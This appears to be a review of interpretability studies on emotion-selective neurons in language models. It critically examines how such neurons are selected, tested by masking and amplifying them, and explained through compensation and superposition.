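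The ratio of 0.48 for anger and disgust is much higher than the average neuron overlap of 0.056 between Wang and colleagues' emotion circuits, while the ratios for happiness with anger or disgust are close to that average. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues' score disadvantages neurons that serve several emotions.

Most pairs of emotions overlap less in the 70B model than in the 8B model. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model has more specialized neurons. The overlap could also have fallen because the assignment rule placed each neuron in fewer sets. A selected neuron belongs to 2.0 sets on average in the 8B model and, given the range above for the 70B total, to between 1.6 and 2.0 in the 70B model. If the average is near 1.6, chance alone would produce less overlap.

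### Neurons for rhetoric, personality and language

A peak in one part of the network is of interest mainly if neurons for other concepts lie elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues compared emotion with four rhetorical devices: metaphor, hyperbole, humor and sarcasm. In the 8B model, the profile for rhetoric resembled the one for emotion, with low values for 25 layers and a peak at the top. They infer that the model uses its top layers to combine the meaning of a text, for both emotion and rhetoric.

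Both profiles may simply reflect the method. If the formula selects neurons with extreme overall activity, or if the curves show activation strength, changing the labels should have little effect on the shape. The rhetoric labels are also seriously confounded, because the examples of each device come from a separate dataset. A "sarcasm neuron" might respond to the online debates that supplied the sarcastic examples, and a "humor neuron" to the format of a short joke.

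For personality, the closest comparison is *Psychological Concept Neurons*, in which Harada and Hamada tested Llama 3 8B on the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire. Each statement describes one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, and the model had to name the trait. They ranked neurons by average precision and kept the top 1,000 for each trait. These neurons were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Neurons for agreeableness were already common in the first layers, while those for negative emotionality, the trait closest to unpleasant emotions, became more common only in the middle and later layers.

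These bands overlap with the middle region where Lee and colleagues found most emotion neurons, which suggests that the middle of the network may be rich in neurons for abstract concepts in general. However, the personality study used about twelve statements per trait and tested over 450,000 neurons, so one trait's statements will rank near the top for many neurons by chance. The statements for a trait also share vocabulary, so some neurons may respond to particular words rather than to the trait.

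As in the emotion studies, information was available in more layers than the neuron profile suggests. In all the models tested, linear classifiers identified the trait with high accuracy from about a fifth of the way up the network to the end. The traits shared far fewer neurons than expected by chance. This partly follows from how the score works, because the statements of two traits can't both rank at the very top for the same neuron.

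Language neurons appear to be distributed differently across layers. Tang and colleagues, whose entropy method Lee and colleagues adapted, found them mainly in the bottom and top layers of LLaMA-2. This makes sense if a model first interprets words in a particular language, then works with meanings that several languages share, and finally produces words in a particular language. Emotion words also appear in the input and sometimes in the output, but a reader usually has to infer an emotion from several words together, so emotion neurons could be more common in the middle layers.

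The best evidence that emotion neurons have their own distribution across layers is that they are concentrated in the middle layers, while language neurons are concentrated at the ends. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and possibly different thresholds. The contrast also depends on which emotion study is used, since Zheng and colleagues found that emotion neurons in the 70B model are distributed similarly to language neurons. A better test would use the same score to select emotion, topic and language neurons in the same model, with texts that vary all three independently.

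### Transfer to other datasets and languages

A neuron that is selective for an emotion in general should be selected on more than one dataset. Maheswaran and Desarkar tested this by counting the neurons selected for the same emotion on every dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected 100 to 300 neurons per layer, but only about 10 to 20 of these were common to all the datasets when the prompt contained an instruction, and fewer than 10 when it didn't. They suspect that some of the additional common neurons respond to the instruction, which was the same for every dataset. The emotion assigned to a neuron also sometimes changed with the prompt.

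The disagreement between datasets is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because a neuron had to pass on every dataset. If a neuron selected on one dataset had an independent 47 per cent chance of being selected on each of the other four, only about 5 per cent of the neurons would be common to all five, or 10 out of 200. Some datasets were also small, so part of the disagreement is probably due to neurons that looked selective by chance.

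Directions in the residual stream transferred much better. Maheswaran and Desarkar paired texts expressing a given emotion with texts expressing another, and found the main direction in which the model's states differed between them. They then tested how often the text with the target emotion had the larger projection on this direction in new pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions computed from the scenarios written by a language model identified the correct text in 89 per cent of cases on average across the other four datasets, compared with 88 per cent for directions computed from the dataset being tested. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer for each emotion, but they show no loss from using another dataset's direction.

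The neurons that pass a cut-off can differ between datasets even if the direction stays the same, because many neurons can contribute to one direction. The vocabulary and style of the texts may affect which ones pass.

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tested whether silencing neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni has similar effects across three speech collections. They selected neurons by the margin on one collection and silenced them while the model processed another, so the test did not require the same neurons to be selected twice. In all six combinations, silencing tended to have the largest effect on the emotion the neurons were selected for. The effect varied in strength, and transfer between two collections was sometimes better in one direction than in the other. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably, perhaps because what counts as neutral depends on the other speech in a collection.

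This result is compatible with the small overlap in the text study. Two datasets can yield largely different sets of neurons, and silencing either set can affect the same emotion. The speech-generation experiments, where the overlap was only 12 per cent, also suggest this. Transfer between speech collections is also an easier test than transfer from tweets to dialogues, because acoustic signs of emotion, such as a raised voice, can occur in every speech collection.

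Maheswaran and Desarkar found that datasets share few emotion neurons even when all the texts are in English. The low overlap that Zhao, Koehn and colleagues found between languages in speech may therefore be partly due to differences between the collections of recordings.

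## Silencing and amplifying emotion neurons

To test whether a model uses the emotion neurons they have located, researchers change the neurons' activations during a run and record how the model's answers change. Two groups did this with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got opposite results for disgust. When Lee and colleagues masked the disgust neurons, the model failed to recognise disgust in most of the dialogues that expressed it. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on disgust rose slightly when they set the disgust neurons they had identified to zero.

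### Zero, mean and resampling masks

A masked neuron still has some activation, and the value the researcher chooses determines what the mask removes. Suppose a neuron's activation on a text with emotion $e$ is

$$a = \mu + d_e + r,$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average over all texts, $d_e$ is its typical deviation for that emotion, and $r$ is whatever else is particular to the text. With $v$ for the write vector, the three usual masks change the residual stream by

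$$\text{zero: } -(\mu+d_e+r)\,v, \qquad \text{mean: } -(d_e+r)\,v, \qquad \text{resampling: } (d_f-d_e+r'-r)\,v.$$

Resampling takes the new activation from another text, which has emotion $f$ and remainder $r'$.

If a neuron has an average activation of 2 and is typically 0.2 higher on angry text, a zero mask removes 2.2 times its write vector on a typical angry text. Only 0.2 of that 2.2 is related to anger. If later layers rely on the remaining constant part of 2, accuracy may fall for every emotion.

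A mean mask leaves the constant part in place, but it can cause other problems. If the researcher averages over angry texts only, the mask preserves the neuron's typical response to anger. If the neuron is at 0 on half of the texts and at 4 on the rest, the mask sets it to 2, a value it never takes on those texts. In a gated layer, if the mask fixes only the gate, the linear branch can still change sign, so the neuron can add its write vector on angry text and subtract it on happy text.

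Resampling sets a neuron only to values it really takes on other texts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used it to study how a language model recalls facts, with replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements removed a layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred word, but the effects of single replacements varied so much that the method needs a fairly large sample. In a study of emotion, replacing an angry text's activation with a happy text's removes evidence of anger but also adds evidence of happiness, so the replacements should come evenly from texts of all the emotions.

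Lee and colleagues don't state which value they used to silence neurons, though it was presumably zero. Zheng and colleagues compared a zero mask with what they call mean substitution, which replaces each selected neuron's activation with the average over all the unselected neurons in the same layer, not with the neuron's own average. If most of the unselected neurons are nearly inactive, the result is close to a zero mask. They suggest that mean substitution had little effect because it left usable information in the neurons, but this is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives every selected neuron in a layer the same value.

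### An early test with random neurons as a control

In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) ran an early causal test on RoBERTa, a BERT-like model that fills in hidden words. They turned a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels into 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a comment expresses remorse. For each task, they trained a prompt made of artificial tokens and left the model unchanged.

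They looked for neurons related to 14 attributes of emotions rather than for remorse neurons. The attributes include how pleasant an emotion is, which facial expression it resembles and what kind of situation causes it. Volunteers rated all 27 emotions on these attributes. A neuron ranked highly for an attribute if pairs of emotions with very different ratings also produced very different activations in that neuron.

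The researchers then set between 1,500 and 6,000 of the model's 36,864 neurons to zero. In each test, they compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Zeroing the attribute neurons did more damage, most clearly at 4,000 neurons. The effect was significant for 12 of the 14 attributes, at least at some set sizes. The more an attribute counted in people's judgments of how similar two emotions are, the more zeroing its neurons tended to affect the model, with an average correlation of 0.47.

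The random control shows that the damage depended on which 4,000 neurons were silenced. However, 4,000 neurons are 11 per cent of the network, and an attribute such as pleasantness applies to every emotion. Li and colleagues found no sign that some groups of the 27 tasks depended on these neurons more than others. Their result is therefore good evidence that the model uses general knowledge about emotions, but not evidence of neurons for single emotions.

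### Masking disgust, surprise and anger in Llama

Lee and colleagues masked the neurons for one emotion at a time while the model chose one of six labels for each held-out dialogue. In the 8B model, masking the 1,598 disgust neurons, about 0.35 per cent of the network, cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent. Masking the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger.

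This contrast is more surprising because the anger and disgust sets probably share about 1,130 neurons. Masking those neurons and about 750 others did not harm anger recognition. Either masking the roughly 470 neurons that belong only to the disgust set caused most of the damage to disgust recognition, or the shared neurons matter for disgust but not for anger.

In the 70B model, masking affected a different emotion. Accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent when the researchers masked the surprise neurons, while masking the disgust neurons left accuracy on disgust almost unchanged.

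Lee and colleagues then masked neurons in only some layers of the 70B model. For surprise, they report that masking lowered accuracy by 4.15 per cent in the bottom layers, 10.46 per cent in the middle layers and 20.75 per cent in all layers. These seem to be relative changes, since masking all layers lowered accuracy from 93.17 to 73.83, which is a fall of 19.3 points but almost exactly 20.75 per cent of the starting value. For disgust, masking the bottom layers may have raised accuracy, and masking the top layers lowered it by 1.63 per cent. For fear, masking the bottom or top layers alone made little difference, and masking all layers lowered accuracy by 2.44 per cent.

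The three layer ranges probably contain different numbers of surprise neurons, so the larger effect of the middle layers on surprise doesn't mean that each neuron there matters more. A fair comparison would mask the same number of surprise neurons in each range.

The researchers also raised the masking ratio from 1 to 5 per cent. They describe the ratio as a share of the emotion's neurons, but masking at 1 per cent already reduced accuracy on surprise as much as masking the full set did. The ratio is therefore probably the entropy cut-off, in which case 5 per cent would mask about five times as many neurons as 1 per cent. Accuracy on anger fell by about 2 per cent at the lowest ratio and by 4 to 5 per cent at the highest. The drop for surprise grew only from just over 20 per cent to 21 or 22 per cent, and accuracy on disgust changed little at any ratio.

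Zheng and colleagues tested the 8B model on DailyDialog and on transcribed or recorded conversations from IEMOCAP, a dataset they had not used to tune their masks. The changes in accuracy on the target emotion were:

| Mask and test data | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, DailyDialog | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Zero, IEMOCAP | +3.24 | +5.11 | +4.39 | +2.37 | −3.72 | +1.68 |
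| Layer average, DailyDialog | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Layer average, IEMOCAP | +4.61 | −1.18 | +4.79 | +5.28 | −4.11 | +4.65 |
| Adaptive, DailyDialog | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |
| Adaptive, IEMOCAP | −7.31 | −6.83 | −10.25 | −6.37 | −12.39 | −11.65 |

Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy for five of the six emotions. Some of the individual changes could be noise, because the test sets may have been small. For hyperbole, a rhetorical device in the same study, the three changes on the original test set are all multiples of 1/89, which suggests that the set had only 89 sentences. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because with both the zero and the layer-average mask, each emotion's accuracy changed in the same direction on DailyDialog as on IEMOCAP.

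The results differ most from those of Lee and colleagues for disgust, where one study found a fall of 59 points and the other a rise of 3.5. The two groups probably silenced very different neurons, since they used different texts and possibly different entropy formulas, so the results don't contradict each other about any particular neuron. But they show that whether a neuron passes an entropy cut-off for disgust doesn't predict the effect of silencing it.

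### Adaptive masking

Zheng and colleagues considered the rise in accuracy counterintuitive and designed another mask to avoid it. Their adaptive method lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for all six emotions on both datasets. They present the drops as causal evidence about the neurons they had located, but the procedure changes three things at once.

First, it acts on the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest relative difference in activation, rather than the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy. In the whole 8B model, that would be about 46,000 neurons instead of fewer than 4,600. Like MAD, the score can select neurons that are less active on the target emotion. It divides by the overall average activation, which can be close to zero when positive and negative activations cancel. A neuron with an average of 0.01 on target sentences and 0.001 overall could then rank near the top even though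 it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Second, the mask scales activations instead of replacing them. The new activation is

$$a'_i = a_i\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{A_i}{A_i^{\max}}\right),$$

where $A_i$ is apparently the neuron's average activation, $A_i^{\max}$ its maximum, and $\alpha$ the strength. If the average is 30 per cent of the maximum, a strength of 1 leaves 70 per cent of the activation. A strength of 5 gives a factor of −0.5, which makes the neuron write half its usual amount in the opposite direction. The formula sets no upper limit on $\alpha$, so what the researchers call attenuation could turn into reversal.

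Third, the researchers kept raising the strength and the selection threshold until accuracy fell on the development data. Because they chose that fall as their stopping point, it does not count as a finding.

The test data are more informative because the researchers made no further adjustments there. If their settings had only happened to hurt a few development sentences, the changes in accuracy on new sentences should have scattered around zero. All twelve changes were negative, so the intervention lowers accuracy in general, even on a dataset from a different source.

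But the interference might lower accuracy whichever neurons it acted on. Strong enough interference with 10 per cent of a network will probably damage performance on any task, and Zheng and colleagues report no test with random neurons. Such a test would have to set the strength for random neurons in the same way, by increasing it on development data until accuracy fell. The published results also omit the effect of the anger mask on sadness and fear, so they don't show whether the mask impairs recognition of one emotion or the naming of emotions in general.

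### Whether other parts of the network compensate

Both groups attribute unexpected results to redundancy, in which other neurons take over from the silenced ones. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy didn't fall for some emotions, and Zheng and colleagues use it to explain why accuracy rose for some. Language models do compensate for damage to some extent, so the explanation is worth examining closely.

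McGrath and colleagues measured the compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also disturb the layers that depend on it. If a layer adds 2 to the score, and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, the later layers have made up 1.5.

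In their examples, replacing the output of an important attention layer caused a slightly later attention layer to contribute more. It also caused late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the score of the preferred word, to lower it less. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so the model had not learned to compensate by being trained with missing parts.

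*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this repair to a scaling step. Before producing its word scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a component can make the stream smaller, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. This multiplies the scores of all the labels by the same factor, so it can restore some of the lost score but can't change which label comes first.

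Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related process in undamaged models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

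This correction could look like compensation by backup neurons. Suppose a layer writes 10 units along some direction and the next layer removes 4, which leaves 6. If masking cuts the first layer's contribution to 5, the next layer removes only 2, which leaves 3, so masking 5 units reduces the final amount by only 3. Patrawala and colleagues also found directions in which the next layer cancels a contribution completely. Masking neurons that write along such a direction would have little lasting effect.

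Some compensation is therefore likely in the Llama experiments, but it doesn't explain the results well. The repair that McGrath and colleagues observed was partial, so it could hide a loss of accuracy but wouldn't by itself produce a gain of 8 points. Compensation would also have to protect happiness much more than disgust in the 8B model, but still protect disgust in the 70B model. Even the 5 per cent cut-off had little effect on disgust in the 70B model, so any backup there must lie outside the neurons with the lowest entropy.

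A better explanation for some of the gains may be that the silenced neurons lowered the score of the correct label. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the word the model prefers, and Gerstner and Schütze found that many late neurons weaken the direction they respond to. Zheng and colleagues found their neurons mainly in the top layers. If those neurons normally lower the score for "anger" when a text is angry, silencing them will make the right answer more likely.

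Researchers can test for compensation directly by masking the neurons while holding every later layer's contribution at its value from the undisturbed run, then comparing the result with an ordinary masked run. If accuracy falls only when the later layers are held fixed, those layers were compensating. If it falls in neither run, the neurons made no direct contribution for other layers to replace. Neither emotion study includes this test, so redundancy remains an untested explanation that would fit any result.

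### Losing an emotion or avoiding its label

The masking results for text have the same ambiguity as the speech-recognition results of Zhao, Schuller and Sisman. When accuracy on disgust falls, the model may no longer distinguish disgust from anger, or it may only have become reluctant to answer "disgust". Let $m$ be the score for "disgust" minus the score for "anger", so that the model answers "disgust" when $m$ is above zero. A change in preference subtracts the same constant $b$ from $m$ for every text. The invented example below has 100 angry and 100 disgusted texts, with $m$ following a bell curve of equal width for each emotion before masking:

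| | Angry texts labelled "anger" | Angry texts labelled "disgust" | Disgusted texts labelled "anger" | Disgusted texts labelled "disgust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Weaker preference for "disgust" | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| No distinction left | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In both cases, accuracy on disgust falls from 90 to 40 per cent, and the misclassified texts are labelled as anger. The two cases differ only on the angry texts. With a weaker preference, the model stops labelling angry texts as disgust, so its accuracy on anger rises, whereas with no distinction left, it makes that error four times as often as before.

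A change in preference does not change the order of the texts by $m$. A random disgusted text has a higher $m$ than a random angry one 97 per cent of the time in the first two rows and 50 per cent of the time in the third. Adding $b$ back to the score for "disgust" would restore every answer in the second row, but adding a constant could not help in the third.

A zero mask can easily cause such a change. If neurons with a steady activation raise the score of the word "disgust", zeroing them lowers that score whatever the text's emotion. A mean mask on the full activation keeps the steady part, so comparing the two masks would give a first indication of how much of a loss is due to preference.

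Some of Lee and colleagues' results suggest that masking neurons changed the model's preferences. When they masked the 70B model's surprise neurons, it often mislabeled surprised dialogues as happy, and its accuracy on happy dialogues rose slightly. If the model had only lost the ability to tell the two emotions apart, it should have mislabeled more happy dialogues as surprised. The small rise isn't strong evidence against a preference effect, because the model already labeled nearly all happy dialogues correctly and had little room to improve.

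Lee and colleagues' error analysis can't settle the question for disgust. When the disgust neurons were masked, the model's wrong answers on disgusted dialogues were mostly anger, and when the anger neurons were masked, its wrong answers on angry dialogues were mostly disgust. They infer that the two emotions share features inside the model. But the second and third rows of the example have exactly the same errors on disgusted texts.

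A change in preference would also explain the gains that Zheng and colleagues found. If zeroing the anger neurons made the model more likely to answer "anger" for any sentence, its accuracy on angry sentences would rise, but it would also label more of the other sentences as angry. This explanation is at least as plausible as redundancy and, unlike redundancy, predicts a rise.

### Adding activation in text models

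Changes in preference matter even more when researchers amplify neurons, because here they are often the aim. Zheng and colleagues took sentences without the target emotion and raised each selected neuron by $\beta$ times its average activation $\bar a_i$ on target sentences. If they applied this to the full activation, the output of one layer changes by

$$\Delta = \beta\sum_i \bar a_i\,v_i.$$

This vector is the same for every token of every sentence, so the method is equivalent to steering with a fixed vector assembled from neurons.

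The reported share of sentences that the model assigned to the target emotion rose clearly for all six emotions. This share is a limited measure of control, because a model that answered "anger" to everything would score 100 per cent when anger was the target. The result shows that adding the vector makes the model more likely to choose the target label, but not that the model now detects signs of anger in the sentence or would write an angry reply.

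In a related experiment, Zheng and colleagues added the average activations of metaphor neurons while the model classified emotions, and they report a marked improvement for fear. Hyperbole helped with all six emotions, while humor made happiness and surprise harder to recognize. They attribute each result to the nature of the rhetorical device, for example saying that a playful tone dilutes happiness. But their formula adds a metaphor activation to the emotion neuron with the same index, which is possible only for neurons in both sets. The experiment may therefore have amplified a small group of shared neurons, and it had no random neurons as a control, so the explanations are speculative.

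### Emotional speech

The study of speech generation by Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues is a harder test because the model has to produce the emotion, not just name it. They multiplied the gates of margin-selected neurons while Qwen2.5-Omni repeated a neutral sentence in a requested emotion. They assessed the speech automatically with a speech-emotion classifier, which works mainly from the sound, and with Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model that may also use the words.

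| Gates multiplied by | Change in success, sound-based judge (points) | Change in success, Qwen3-Omni (points) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 19.3 |
| 1.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 20.7 |
| 2 | +4.3 | +3.6 | 29.7 |
| 3 | +8.9 | +20.7 | 203.7 |

Amplifying the neurons for a different emotion had almost no effect on success at any strength, so this is not a general increase in expressiveness. Amplification also introduced errors in the wording. The error rate can exceed 100 per cent because every added word counts as an error. At the highest strength there were twice as many errors as words in the original sentence, so the model was evidently no longer repeating it. Qwen3-Omni's sudden jump may partly reflect emotional words the model added. Up to a factor of 1.5, the wording suffered little, but the gain was at most 2 points.

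The researchers also tried adding a constant to the gates and setting a minimum value for them, but neither worked consistently across emotions. Setting the gates to zero lowered the success rate for the matching emotion, which they take as further evidence that the neurons contribute to emotional speech. This test is almost uninformative for anger because the success rate was already too low to fall much. According to the sound-based judge, the unaltered model produced angry speech in only 0.13 per cent of attempts.

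In a listening test, 20 people compared 100 pairs of recordings, each with one from the unaltered model and one made with the neurons' gates doubled. They preferred the altered version for the requested emotion in 62 per cent of comparisons and the original in 27 per cent, and were undecided in the rest. Anger had the smallest majority, at 54 per cent. This confirms that people can hear the difference, but it doesn't show that they would prefer these recordings to ones made by amplifying random neurons or another emotion's neurons, because the test didn't include any.

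When the researchers tested speakers whose recordings they had not used to select the neurons, the effect remained strong for anger, weakened for surprise and sadness, and disappeared for happiness. Happiness neurons may therefore partly reflect how particular people sound when happy. The same procedure had almost no effect in the module that turns the model's output into sound, which suggests the emotion is largely determined before that stage.

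### When internal readings and answers diverge

An intervention can change what a classifier predicts from a model's internal state much more than it changes the model's answer. The clearest example is in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, a study of personality traits. Harada and Hamada set selected neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their normal range and those for the correct trait to the 1st percentile. They then checked whether Llama 3 8B's label (such as "extraversion") for a questionnaire statement changed to the target trait.

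Altering the top 30 per cent of neurons in layer 16 changed the prediction of a linear classifier on that layer's state to the target in over 80 per cent of cases for some traits. The same change had almost no effect on the labels the model generated. Altering the same share of neurons across the whole model changed the generated labels to the target in at most about 50 per cent of cases, and in far fewer for some traits.

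The classifier reads the residual stream close to where the altered neurons write, so it picks up their contributions before most of the network has processed them. Much the same is true of Wang and colleagues' projections on emotion directions. The generated label depends on another 15 or so layers, which may not use the change or may counteract it. A classifier trained on normal states may also make confident predictions about states that never occur in practice.

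When Harada and Hamada tried to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "extraversion" instead. They suggest that extraversion shares more neurons with the other traits. Alternatively, the model could favor that label when its normal processing is disturbed, which is another reason to count all the answers and not only the intended ones.

### Controls for a sound test

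The studies differ widely in the alternatives they can exclude:

| Study | Random neurons | Effects on other emotions or traits | Strength of the intervention | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same number | Every attribute tested on all 27 emotions | Zero mask, seven set sizes | New comments from the same collection |
| Lee and colleagues | None reported | Reported | Five masking ratios | New dialogues from the same generator |
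| Zheng and colleagues, adaptive mask | None reported | Not reported | Increased until accuracy fell | New sentences and a second dataset |
| Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues | Same number | Reported | Four strengths | New sentences and new speakers |
| Harada and Hamada | None reported | Reported | Fixed percentiles | Apparently the same 60 statements |

An experiment that masks emotion neurons should at least include a control that masks random neurons. These should match the selected neurons in layer and in the size of the vectors they write to the residual stream, and it helps to draw many random sets. If masking the disgust neurons does more damage than masking does in 99 of 100 random sets, the result is unlikely to be due to which neurons were drawn for the control.

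Masking the neurons selected for the other emotions provides a second control. For every mask, the researcher should publish the full table of true emotions against answers, and a measure that a constant preference for one label can't change, such as how well each label's score ranks the texts. Running the test both with the neurons set to zero and with each set to its own mean would show how much the result depends on removing steady activity.

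Researchers should choose the neurons, the mask and its strength before looking at the test data, and report results for every strength they use. Any tuning must apply equally to the control neurons. When the model generates text or speech, judges should choose among all the emotions without knowing the target, and a separate check should confirm that the model still does the task. For the Llama conflict, the most useful experiment would mask each group's disgust neurons on both groups' test data, with matched random sets of neurons for comparison.

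## Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

When Lee and colleagues masked the disgust neurons they had identified in Llama 3.1 8B, the model failed to recognise most examples of disgust, but masking the disgust neurons identified by Zheng and colleagues slightly improved its accuracy. These conflicting results are easier to understand if recognising disgust involves many neurons, most of them polysemantic. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks.

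### More features than neurons

In this theory, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as anger or a mention of football, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses more feature directions than it has neurons. Some of these directions overlap slightly, so a feature that is present can make others seem slightly present too, which is called interference.

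Take two neurons whose activations can be negative, as in a gated layer, and three features: anger, cooking and football. The network can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{anger}} = (1,\,0), \qquad w_{\text{cooking}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad w_{\text{football}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

On a text about cooking, the two activations are −0.5 and 0.87. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. The dot product is 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so the layer gets 1 for cooking and 0 for the others. It can therefore recover any of the three features exactly if that feature occurs alone.

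On an angry text about cooking, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Anger and cooking each read as 0.5, half the correct value. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel and every reading is zero.

The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature occurs independently on 1 per cent of tokens, 98 per cent of the tokens with anger have neither of the other two features. If each occurs on half of all tokens, only 25 per cent do.

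Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

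*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Anger is probably rare in language models' training text, which includes a lot of code and reference material. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which such neurons arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favors sparse activations.

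### Why single neurons may still be special

Rotating the three directions by 45 degrees leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the later layer gets the same readings as before if its reading directions rotate too. The individual neurons, however, look very different:

| Text about | Neuron 1, original | Neuron 2, original | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
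| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

In the original arrangement, neuron 1 is above zero only on angry text, so it would look perfectly selective for anger if we counted positive activations. Silencing it removes the anger reading entirely but also lowers the readings for cooking and football from 1 to 0.75.

After the rotation, neuron 1 has a positive activation on anger and football. Silencing it halves the anger reading and barely affects football. The cooking reading drops the most, from 1 to 0.07. On a cooking text, the anger reading is now 0.18, so the later layer would classify the text as angry. A researcher who had recorded only positive activations would have no reason to expect the effect on cooking.

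One can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing what the network computes, so nothing favors an arrangement in which one dimension represents only anger. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

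In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found both polysemantic neurons and neurons that seem to track one concept. They studied seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained classifiers to detect over 100 features, limiting each classifier to a few neurons.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched the early layers for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations still separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly, as expected if the layer stores compounds in superposition.

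In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the language or type of a text. One is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Another is active on French text. Fixing a French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the error by only 0.2 per cent.

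These neurons are the study's best evidence that a neuron can have a single function, but Gurnee and colleagues emphasize that this is hard to prove. To prove it for the French neuron, one would have to define what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. That neuron was also active on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons were inactive in programmers' comments.

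A concept may also consist of several features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports, but most turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. None of these neurons represents athletes in general, but together they can identify an athlete. Anger could work the same way, with separate neurons for irritation at a delay and outrage at an injustice. Anger could also be a combination of more general features, such as unpleasantness and blame. In either case, a search for anger neurons would find neurons that help identify anger, but none that represents anger as a whole.

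### Rare emotions and false alarms

Even a neuron with a strong preference for anger can be active mostly on text that isn't angry. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 per cent of angry tokens and 0.5 per cent of all others, and 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text are angry. A million tokens then include 10,000 angry ones, and the neuron is active on 500 of them. It is also active on 4,950 of the other 990,000. The share of its activations that fall on angry tokens is

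$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.005} = \frac{500}{5{,}450} \approx 0.09.$$

Anger is present only 9 per cent of the times the neuron is active. In a dataset with six equally common emotions, the figure is 67 per cent. The neuron's entropy in that dataset is 1.17, lower than neuron A's 1.50, so it would rank as more selective.

| Share of tokens that are angry | Share of the neuron's activations on angry tokens |
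|---|---|
| One sixth (balanced emotion data) | 67% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The calculation also assumes that the neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of all other text. Researchers usually estimate this rate from text that expresses other emotions. If the neuron also responds to some symbol in computer code, the true rate could be much higher, and researchers would not see this in a dataset of emotional dialogues.

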